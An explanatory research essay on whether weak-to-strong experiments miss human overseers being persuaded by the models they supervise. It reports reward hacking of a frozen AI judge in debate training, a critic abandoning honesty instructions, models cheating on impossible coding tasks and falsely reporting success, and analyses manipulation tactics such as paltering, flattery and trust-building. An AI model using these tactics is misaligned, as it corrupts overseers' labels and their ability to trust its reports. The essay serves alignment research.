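# Can Human Overseers Be Persuaded Where Frozen Labelers Cannot? What Weak-to-Strong Experiments Leave Out

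## How a small model stands in for a human supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization is a topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns whether a capable model can learn from a less capable supervisor's labels and end up more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers ultimately care about the case where a human supervises a system that understands the task better than she does. In 2023 a team at OpenAI proposed studying that case by analogy, with a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system, and most later work has done the same. How far the analogy holds is open to question, because a human supervisor may change her mind after reading what the strong model writes, whereas the small model produces all its labels before the large model it will teach has written anything.

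### The supervision problem

A standard way to train chat assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. The assistant therefore learns from a prediction of human approval, which can be no better informed than the people who gave the feedback unless the reward model generalizes past their mistakes.

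Human supervision works well when people can tell good behavior from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer would be a weak supervisor relative to such a model, because they could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the code is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

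According to Burns and colleagues, most earlier research on this problem either relied on theory or toy problems, or studied people supervising the models of the time, which did not yet surpass them. The team wanted an experiment that could run on existing models while keeping the supervisor less capable than the model it supervised.

### The experiment step by step

Burns and colleagues started from datasets whose correct answers they knew. In a typical language task, an item is a question with one candidate answer, and the label records whether the answer is right. They split each dataset in half. On the first half they fine-tuned a small pretrained model, meaning that they trained it further on this one task, with the correct labels. This model was the weak supervisor. They then had it label the second half, and kept its predictions, mistakes included, as the weak labels. (For language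 tasks these were probabilities, so they also carried how sure the small model was.)

Next they fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with correct supervision. A real supervisor of a superhuman model could not measure this ceiling, since nobody would have the correct labels. The experimenters had those labels and withheld them from the strong student to simulate that situation.

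All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The smallest were roughly as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments used three kinds of task. The first consisted of 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third used the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and the model had to predict which of two responses a person preferred.

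It isn't obvious that the student should ever outperform its supervisor, because training rewards it for reproducing the weak labels, and with unlimited data it should learn to reproduce their errors too. Pretraining is the reason it might still do better. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate that concept, not teach it. Burns and colleagues call this eliciting what the strong model already knows.

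Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of test items right, the student gets 80%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, one that reached the ceiling would score 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would score below 0. All three accuracies are measured against the correct answers, and PGR doesn't show why the supervisor made its errors.

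### What Burns and colleagues found

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, students trained with plain fine-tuning recovered about half the performance gap overall, though the fraction recovered (PGR) varied considerably. It was often above 0.5 for the largest students, but the median was only about 0.25 when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student.

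It is this last pairing that the best-known result concerns. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak label. In effect the training target becomes a blend,

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{weak label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no}$$

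with the weight α rising from 0 to as much as 0.75 early in training. By then three quarters of what the largest students learned from was their own opinion. The median PGR for the widest gap rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In the plainer terms of OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the research, a GPT-4 that learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method also used the fact that the two answers were about equally common in the data, which makes it hard to carry over to open-ended tasks.

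Results were weaker in chess, where PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. Results improved when training went up in several small steps, with each model labeling data for the next larger one.

The reward modeling results were poor, and they arguably matter most for RLHF because human judgment enters through the reward model. Students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth. The confidence loss did not help on this data. Extra training on the text of the responses, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining that with stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment required the correct labels, so a real supervisor could not do it. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often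 rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The weak-to-strong experiments also left out the last step of RLHF, measuring how accurate the reward models were but not training an assistant against them. No strong student in the main experiments wrote a response in order to earn a good label.

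### Where the work stands in 2025 and 2026

Many papers have studied this topic, but Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that only 2 to 20 researchers work on it full time. The basic effect seems real. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families and found that the effect is absent early and emerges as pretraining progresses, which fits the idea that the supervisor elicits knowledge the student already has. Improvements have been harder to confirm. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried several modifications, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

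Success on one dataset may also not carry over to the next. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one human preference dataset and tested them on others. One student had a PGR of 1537.5% on its home dataset but did worse than its weak supervisor on another. (The PGR was so high only because the supervisor was already almost at the ceiling, which made a small gain about fifteen times the gap.) Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, raise a similar worry about related methods, which use labels only for easy items or no labels at all. Tidy test datasets make those methods look better than they are, and none of the methods they tried worked reliably on messier ones.

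In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set had in effect become part of the development process. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding when the researchers applied it to those tasks. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained half a point, which is within the noise. The 0.97 is best taken as a result about two small models and one dataset. Anthropic states that the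 weak model "stands in for humans", and in all of these weak-to-strong experiments a model supplied the weak labels.

### The differences that Burns and colleagues named

Burns and colleagues named two remaining disanalogies, or ways their setup differs from the problem it represents.

Burns and colleagues call one difference between their experiments and human supervision imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. Such a model, trained on human labels, might learn to output what a human would say, including the errors. The strong students of 2023 had no comparable training in predicting small language models, and the larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than the smaller ones did. Good generalization may therefore have been easier to achieve than it would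 be with human supervisors. In one variant, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by writing the weak label into the prompt, and nearly all of the student's gain over its supervisor disappeared. They also found that the kind of error in the labels matters as well as the number.

The other problem is pretraining leakage. The strong models' pretraining data already included a lot of human text about the test tasks, such as science questions and answers on web forums. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in its training data in that form, which could make it harder for a weak supervisor to draw out. In a partial check, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. PGR was around 0.5, so a weak supervisor can draw out at least some latent knowledge of this kind.

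Both of these would make the published results too optimistic, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. They do not discuss a supervisor who gives a wrong label because the strong model persuaded her to. The closest they come is a general remark that human errors may differ in type from those of weak models, and an invitation to identify further disanalogies, either of which could cover persuasion.

One of their stated assumptions may help explain the omission. They assume that pretrained base models, the raw models before any fine-tuning, will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so will not be deceptive at the start. A model with no goals has no motive to mislead its supervisor. But the assumption covers only the model at the outset, and training a model to win human approval can reward convincing text whether or not the model has any long-term aim. They also say that researchers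 still need to test the assumption.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" proposes testing whether a small model is a good stand-in by having humans such as third-graders, who are about eight or nine, supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results are similar. These experiments would be slower than the original ones, which were fast partly because they didn't need people. Using human labelers would not be enough to show whether a supervisor can be persuaded, because a child who labels items without seeing anything from the strong model is as cut off from its arguments as GPT-2 was.

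Other research, called scalable oversight, does let the supervisor hear from the strong model. It aims to produce better labels, whereas weak-to-strong training tries to generalize well from bad ones. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. In debate, two experts, usually AI models, argue for opposing answers before a judge, the human or model that decides which answer is right. In another form of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic attacks it. The judge typically knows less than the debaters, and researchers hope that each side will expose the other's false claims. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge must decide whether to believe it with no opponent to point out omissions.

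## What makes an overseer open to persuasion, and what freezing a labeler removes

A judge in a consultancy can reach the wrong answer because the expert showed her good evidence that happened to support it, lied to her, flattered her, or found wording that reliably misleads readers like her. All of these might count as persuasion in everyday speech, but they need separate names because a language model that stands in for the judge may be exposed to some of them and not others, depending on how the experiment uses it.

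### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and adversarial error

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, and separates rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives the listener relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves her room to reflect, so it works only if the evidence holds up when she examines it. It is also open, in that the listener usually knows someone is trying to change her mind, as *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) points out.

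Manipulation has no agreed definition. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories into three families, each of which has trouble with some ordinary examples:

- Manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Taken literally, this leaves out guilt trips and charm, because the target still deliberates. Taken loosely, it includes dressing up for a job interview.
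- Manipulation is trickery that plants something faulty in the target's mind, such as a false belief, a misplaced fear or an excessive focus on a minor point. Nagging and peer pressure don't fit.
- Manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. That covers nagging, but not tricks.

Susser and colleagues offer a more precise version of the trickery view, in which manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The usual objection is that guilt trips and nagging manipulate people openly. Susser and colleagues suspect that these are mostly failed attempts at concealment, and would say that manipulation succeeds only if the target doesn't notice it. Akbulut and colleagues use a working definition that suits experiments better, in which manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The word "deliberately" is hard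 to apply when the manipulator is a language model.

Deception is narrower. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the traditional definition, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing her to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception can involve true statements or no statements at all, but it has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. Many philosophers use "mislead" for the wider category that includes causing false beliefs by accident. Both Susser and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

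An adversarial error is a wrong output that a labeler gives because some process has searched for inputs it gets wrong. The process may be an attacker's program or ordinary training that rewards whatever the labeler approves of. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers have long known that they can search for small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. The labeler need not hold beliefs or follow an argument, so the term applies to a tiny classifier as well as to a person.

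A persuaded error is a wrong label that the overseer would not have given without the model's argument. The term describes a result, whatever method produced it. Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which is always present, from the harm in its outcome, which may or may not follow. Someone who only wants accurate labels cares about the outcome. The method still matters for prevention, since a rule against lying does not stop an honest argument from leading the overseer to a wrong label.

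### Testing the definitions on hard cases

Suppose a reviewer has to label whether a piece of code works, and the model that wrote it argues that it does, because the code passed all 400 existing tests and the documentation for the library it uses guarantees the behavior it relies on. Both claims are true, but the documentation is wrong about one rare input, and the code fails there. Logicians would not call the argument sound, because its premises don't guarantee its conclusion, but it is a good argument in the everyday sense, and a sensible reviewer might well accept it. She would then have made a persuaded error without being manipulated. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the earlier work behind Akbulut and colleagues' definitions, allows for such cases, since it recognizes that rational persuasion can have harmful results when people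 lack access to all the important information.

If the model had detected the mistake in the documentation and kept quiet about it to get a good label, the same words would be deceptive. The reviewer's label would be wrong in either case, and nobody could tell the two cases apart by reading the transcript.

Selective quotation is a more familiar form of the same problem. A model might quote a medical article's finding that a drug lowered blood pressure and omit the next sentence, which reports that the effect disappeared within a month. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement meant to imply something false, and they generally count it as deception if it works. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping somebody off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. A reviewer who only confirms that the quoted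 words appear in the article will miss the omission. To catch it, she has to read the surrounding text, which is the work she hoped the model would save her.

Flattery is harder to classify, because it need not create any false belief about the item. For example, a model might tell a reviewer that she has an unusually good eye for this kind of code, and she might warm to it and mark a borderline answer as correct. Charm like this is a hard case for the trickery theories. Susser and colleagues would ask whether she noticed how the compliment was influencing her. For labeling, the more practical question is whether she would have given the same label without the compliment. If she would have, the compliment did not damage the data, however manipulative it was.

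The most important case for AI training is a model that misleads without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between incentive and intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Training can produce the influence without the planning. Carroll and colleagues say that models trained with RLHF likely have an incentive to win approval by any available means. They mention the authoritative tone that language models often take even when they are wrong, possibly because human labelers were fooled by the tone into approving such answers and training then made it more common.

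On the traditional definition, which requires intent, this is misleading but not deceptive. DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes a definition without intent, borrowed from biologists who study false signals among animals. An agent deceives a person if she registers a signal from it, or the absence of one, and responds in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true, when X is false. The benefit can be higher reward or lower loss. Requiring a benefit separates deception from ordinary mistakes, since a false statement that earns approval will tend to recur, while there is no reason for training to reinforce one that earns the model nothing. The paper's definition of manipulation follows the same pattern, with bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure in place of the false signal. The paper acknowledges that it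 is broad enough to include jokes and plot twists.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Some hold that a person can manipulate through recklessness about her methods, without consciously planning to, and a similar standard might cover software that is insensitive to how its influence works. Others would say that what such software does only resembles manipulation. The dispute matters little for the accuracy of labels. It matters more for predicting a model's behavior, because a model that plans its influence would presumably change tactics with a different overseer, while one that had merely picked up an authoritative tone would keep using it.

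### What can change in a human overseer

An argument about one item can also affect a person's labels on items that it never mentions. To see how, write the label that an overseer gives to the item at step $t$ as

$$y_t = H(x_t, m_t, s_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the item, $m_t$ is whatever the strong model has written to her about it, and $s_t$ is the state of mind in which she reaches it. Her state changes as she works:

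$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t, m_t)$$

In the simplest kind of persuaded error, $H(x_t, m_t, s_t)$ is wrong but the label would have been right without the message. The model has changed the overseer's belief about one item. The damage is one bad label, and showing her the correct answer would probably repair it.

The model can also change how much an overseer trusts it. Suppose a reviewer normally checks every piece of code herself and catches 80% of the faulty ones. After a week in which the model's explanations prove accurate, she starts checking only half. If 20 of the next 100 pieces contain a bug, she will catch about 8 instead of 16, even if the model writes nothing misleading about the ones she misses. The extra misses still count as persuaded errors if the model's earlier messages led her to check less, but an experiment that only compared labels with and without the current message would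 not detect them.

Her trust may have been reasonable, since a good track record is evidence and checking everything takes a lot of work. But trust can also rise for bad reasons. Gaslighting, which both the encyclopedia and DeepMind list as a manipulative tactic, makes people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on someone else's. According to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, this sort of tactic may also leave the target more vulnerable to the next one.

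A third possibility is that her standards shift. After reading hundreds of long, well-formatted answers, a labeler may come to regard length and formatting as part of what makes an answer good. She would then mark down short answers from other models, even those that never tried to influence her. An answer key would expose the change on a mathematics problem, but when the question is which of two replies is more considerate, the only key may be the judgments of people like her.

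It is hard to tell how much of any such shift the model caused. Carroll and colleagues, writing about recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, note that preferences also change when nobody manipulates them, so a researcher needs to estimate how those preferences would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues also expect more opportunities for manipulation when a system optimizes over many steps than when it optimizes over one. This applies more to trust and standards than to beliefs about single items, because winning someone's confidence usually takes a while.

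### Four meanings of "frozen"

Describing the weak supervisor in Burns and colleagues' experiments as frozen combines four separate facts about it:

- Its parameters stay fixed while it labels.
- It gives all its labels before the student produces any output.
- The student has no say in which items it labels.
- It never reads anything that the student has written.

Other labelers share some of these properties but not others.

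| Labeler | Fixed parameters? | Labels come first? | Items independent of the student? | Student's text kept out? | How the student's output can cause a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier in Burns and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It cannot |
| Reward model scoring a policy's outputs | Yes, within a training run | No | Partly: developers pick the prompts, the policy writes the responses | No | Adversarial error |
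| Model judge reading arguments | Yes, if developers freeze it | No | Partly, as above | No | Adversarial error, and arguably persuasion |
| Human labeling blind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | It cannot, though she may tire or drift |
| Human in conversation with the model | No | No | Often not, since the model's replies steer what comes up | No | Persuasion of every kind, including changes in trust and standards |

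(A policy is the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model in training.)

The reward model and blind human rows show that fixed parameters are neither sufficient nor necessary to protect a labeler from the student. A reward model has fixed parameters but is still open to exploitation. A human who labels blind is safe from the student's arguments, even though her beliefs and standards change all the time. In the notation above, freezing a labeler removes the update rule $U$, but the label can still depend on the message $m_t$. Keeping the student's text away from the human removes $m_t$, so her state may still change, but not in response to that text. The weak-to-strong setup rules out persuasion because the labeler never receives the student's messages.

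Carroll and colleagues make this precise with diagrams that connect a system's actions to its reward through the things those actions affect. The system has an incentive to control something, such as a person's belief, when a path runs from its actions through that thing to its reward. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, no such path runs through the supervisor. If the labeler reads the student's text before labeling, and the label feeds into the student's reward, the path exists. The student may still fail to exploit it, for instance because it had too little training to learn how.

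A student that could choose which problems its supervisor labeled would also have a limited way to influence the labels. Without presenting any argument, it might choose problems where the supervisor tends to err in the student's favor. Philosophers have a similar example. A man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man tampered with the officer's beliefs, but he got past the psychiatrist only by gaming the system.

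One of Burns and colleagues' tasks comes closer to having a channel for persuasion than the table suggests. In the reward modeling task, the small model read assistant responses, and Burns and colleagues mention that some of these could have come from stronger models. The student hadn't written them to please this supervisor, so the supervisor was still safe from persuasion by the student. But the "correct" labels in that task were the choices of people who had read the responses. If a response had persuaded someone to prefer the worse answer, the dataset would record that preference as correct, and a student that learned the same preference would have a higher PGR.

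Burns and colleagues suggest one test of an open channel for future work, which is to optimize a policy against a reward model that generalized well from weak labels and see whether the reward model holds up.

### What happens when a model trains against a fixed judge

Researchers already had some evidence on this for ordinary reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a team at OpenAI used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate its preferences, and then optimized a policy against a proxy. The proxy's score kept going up. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the policy simply generated many answers and kept the one that the proxy liked best, the gold score followed

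$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original model (the KL divergence). The term with α is the initial improvement, and the term with β is the damage from exploiting the proxy's mistakes, which eventually wins. For a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the team could predict how high the gold score would get before it turned down.

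*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime where a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward, and notes that true reward also rises and then falls in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Every labeler in the OpenAI experiment had fixed parameters, but the proxies were still overoptimized. The fixed parameters made this easy to measure because the gold model's standards could not change. Real annotators' standards might drift toward whatever the policy was producing.

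A reward model only outputs a score. A language model that reads a solution, reasons about it in words and gives a verdict is more like a human overseer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against such a judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward.) The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen throughout. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Neither the policy nor the judge saw those answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

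For each problem, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. They ran the judge eight times on each solution, and the reward was the fraction of verdicts in the policy's favor. They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts match the truth perfectly and around 0 when they carry no information. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a judge that approved everything would score higher as the policy improved.

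With no opponent, the policy learned some mathematics and then learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. The solutions increasingly contained text that influenced the verdict without improving the mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its parameters had not changed, so the difference came from the text it was given. In a person, we would call the same change a slip in standards, or perhaps misplaced trust.

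Kenton and colleagues then had the same policy model also play a critic that read the solution and argued against it. The critic's reward was the share of verdicts the solver lost. With the critic added, the judge's performance held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining as it had before.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
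| Judge also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward from verified answers, no judge | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that the critic recovered 45% of the gap. They measure that gap from the judge-only result, whereas PGR as Burns and colleagues define it starts from the weak supervisor's performance. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. Taking that as the supervisor's accuracy gives a PGR of roughly 0.56 without the critic and 0.76 with it. The comparison is loose, since solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills, but it shows that a weak judge can teach a stronger model quite a lot before the exploitation takes over. Those are peak values, though, and a real overseer couldn't tell when training had reached the peak, so the stability of the critic runs matters more than their two extra points.

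It is unclear how much the critic achieved. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in exploitation, although it wouldn't obviously explain a higher peak. The comparison pools four debate runs and three judge-only runs, with a single run on verified answers.

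The critic also exploited the judge's bias toward long text. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without some such restriction.

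In these experiments, the incentive predicted the behavior much better than the stated aim did. The standard instructions told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, the reward had overridden those instructions, and the critic rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before.

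### Is exploiting a fixed judge a form of persuasion?

If the judge's decline were only adversarial error, we could infer little from it about human overseers, who have different weaknesses. Two further results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that much of the decline was adversarial error.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the data. A policy that learned from verified answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on, while a policy that learned from the judge had a much smaller gap in reward. They infer that convincing the judge generalizes more easily than mathematics does, probably because the judge makes much the same exploitable errors from one question to the next. A real argument about a geometry problem doesn't help with a problem about prime numbers, so text that convinces the judge equally well on both probably isn't doing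 so by argument.

In the other experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic during training whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. A separate run showed that the critic model could tell right solutions from wrong ones, yet it learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have seldom moved from its initial assessment; the researchers did not establish which. Either way, a labeler that is easy to fool and hard to correct isn't responding to reasons the way rational persuasion requires.

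However, the judge sometimes responded to reasons. It was convinced when the critic pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped. Kenton and colleagues also ran a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its answer. A single critic could easily sway this judge with false claims. When the solver could reply, the judge went back to discussing mathematical details and its verdicts held up better, even though the reply relied on emphasis and accusation. A labeler whose verdicts improve when it hears the other side has at least some of what makes people open to argument.

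So the distinction is probably one of degree, and we can measure it without deciding whether a language model has beliefs. A labeler is open to reasons to the extent that good arguments change its verdicts more than bad ones do. By that standard, the frozen judge was somewhat open to reasons and very open to exploitation. People are also open to both. An authoritative tone can fool a human labeler without giving her a reason, and if a model learns to use that tone through trial and error in training, her mistake is both an adversarial error and a persuaded error.

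These results make it hard to claim that a fixed labeler is safe from the model it supervises once it reads what that model writes. They don't measure how often humans would fail. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and policy had similar architectures and training data, and that people overseeing a much stronger system might make different kinds of mistakes. They also expect an AI judge to have more trouble telling persuasive text from sound reasoning on subjective questions than in mathematics.

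Unlike a person, a frozen judge also evaluates each solution with no memory of earlier ones. A policy therefore can't build up trust over a week of good work and then exploit it, but repeating a tactic also doesn't make the judge more likely to reject it. A tactic that fooled the judge once went on to appear in nearly every solution, and it kept working. A human reviewer who saw the same move in a hundred solutions in a row would have a fair chance of noticing.

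## The argument that weak-to-strong results are too optimistic

Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to exploit a judge that read its solutions. The supervisors in standard weak-to-strong experiments are safe from this, but the people they stand in for may not be, so the published results may promise too much. The argument goes as follows:

1. Real overseers will read what the strong model writes before they label.
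2. Some of that text will favor wrong answers, either because the model intends it or because training happened to reward it.
3. The text will sway people often enough to matter.
4. The resulting errors will hurt the student at least as much as a small model's errors do.
5. Current weak-to-strong experiments contain no such errors.

Therefore, their results overstate what human supervision would achieve.

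Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, but parts of it are in print. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* comes closest. It describes a student whose tests are written and graded by a less intelligent teacher, and who learns to give answers that earn high grades even when he knows they are flawed. Similarly, if a model can predict when fallible annotators will misjudge an answer, rewarding it for answers they judge correct may teach it to exploit their mistakes. The document discusses weak-to-strong generalization separately, and the bad outcome it names there is the student model imitating the overseer's mistakes.

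### Two kinds of optimism, and what PGR hides

Weak-to-strong results could be too optimistic in two ways. First, real labels could be less accurate than the experiments assume. An overseer who labels 70% of items correctly by herself might manage only 60% after reading the model's arguments. Second, the student could learn less from labels of equal accuracy. Suppose two sets of labels are both 60% accurate, but the errors are scattered in one and follow the model's arguments in the other. A student might ignore the scattered errors and learn the others.

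PGR is a poor guide to the accuracy of the labels. Rearranging its definition gives

$$\text{student} = (1-\text{PGR})\cdot\text{supervisor} + \text{PGR}\cdot\text{ceiling}$$

With a PGR of 0.5, the student scores halfway between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor then loses 10 points, the student loses 5 and PGR stays the same. The table gives invented cases, all with a strong ceiling of 90%.

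| Case | Supervisor | Student | PGR | PGR measured from the unaided 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor works unaided | 70% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Persuaded supervisor, student recovers half the gap | 60% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Persuaded supervisor, student recovers more | 60% | 78% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Persuaded supervisor, student learns most of the errors | 60% | 62% | 0.07 | −0.40 |
| Arguments make the supervisor more accurate | 80% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

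Three of these cases have a PGR of 0.5, although the student's accuracy ranges from 75% to 85%. When the persuaded supervisor's student reaches 78%, PGR is higher than in the unaided case even though the student is less accurate. PGR does reflect the damage when the student reaches only 62%. Of the 18 points lost in that case, 5 come from the labels being less accurate and 13 from the student learning less from them.

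That split makes the generous assumption that the student would have recovered half the gap from any supervisor who was 60% accurate. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that PGR fell as the supervisor got smaller, even though no persuasion was involved. To isolate the effect of persuasion, an experimenter would need to compare against labels that are equally inaccurate for some other reason.

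The last column shows a simple improvement, which is to measure the gap from the supervisor's unaided performance. This reveals both harm and benefit, as does reporting the raw accuracies. But it only helps in experiments, where the correct labels exist. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay from the OpenAI team behind the original experiments, describes using weak-to-strong training on tasks that nobody can check as a "leap of faith on generalization", which its author does not favor.

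### Will overseers read the model's text?

According to the same essay, the small models are temporary and "eventually we want to use supervision from humans". It sketches several ways to collect that supervision. In one, people compare responses with help from an AI assistant, and the strongest available model learns to predict their preferences. In another, people judge debates, and the strong model learns to extend their verdicts to new debates. Either way, the overseer reads model-written text before she labels anything, and in a debate that text is meant to convince her.

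Some exposure is also hard to avoid when the model produced the item being labeled. A reviewer labeling a million lines of code will see the comments, which may explain why the code is correct.

The premise would be false if developers took their labels from people who had seen nothing from the model, which is possible for some purposes. The essay also describes training a model to be truthful on questions that people can answer, in the hope that it will be truthful on questions they can't. People could label the answerable questions with a textbook and no AI, and such blind labeling is the most direct answer to the whole argument. It is least practical for tasks that a person can't start without help, which are the tasks that motivate weak-to-strong research. The relevant evidence is what labelers have on their screens when they choose a label.

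### Will the text favor wrong answers?

In consultancy and most forms of debate, a model sometimes tries to persuade its overseer of a wrong answer because researchers have assigned it that answer. For other kinds of oversight, one objection rests on the assumption that pretrained base models have no long-term goals. Burns and colleagues hope to draw out what a "capable but safe" base model knows and use that knowledge to create an aligned model that may have goals. On this plan, the student is not trying to persuade anyone while it learns from the labels.

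This is a good reply to the worry about a scheming student. But persuasive text can also come from feedback training, even if the student has no goals. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen with AI agents that do safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which explicitly sets scheming aside. If reviewers consistently miss certain errors, training on their feedback discourages the errors they notice and leaves the rest. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

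Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models already produce misleading work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures reflect what models do when they are stuck more than how often their ordinary explanations mislead. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

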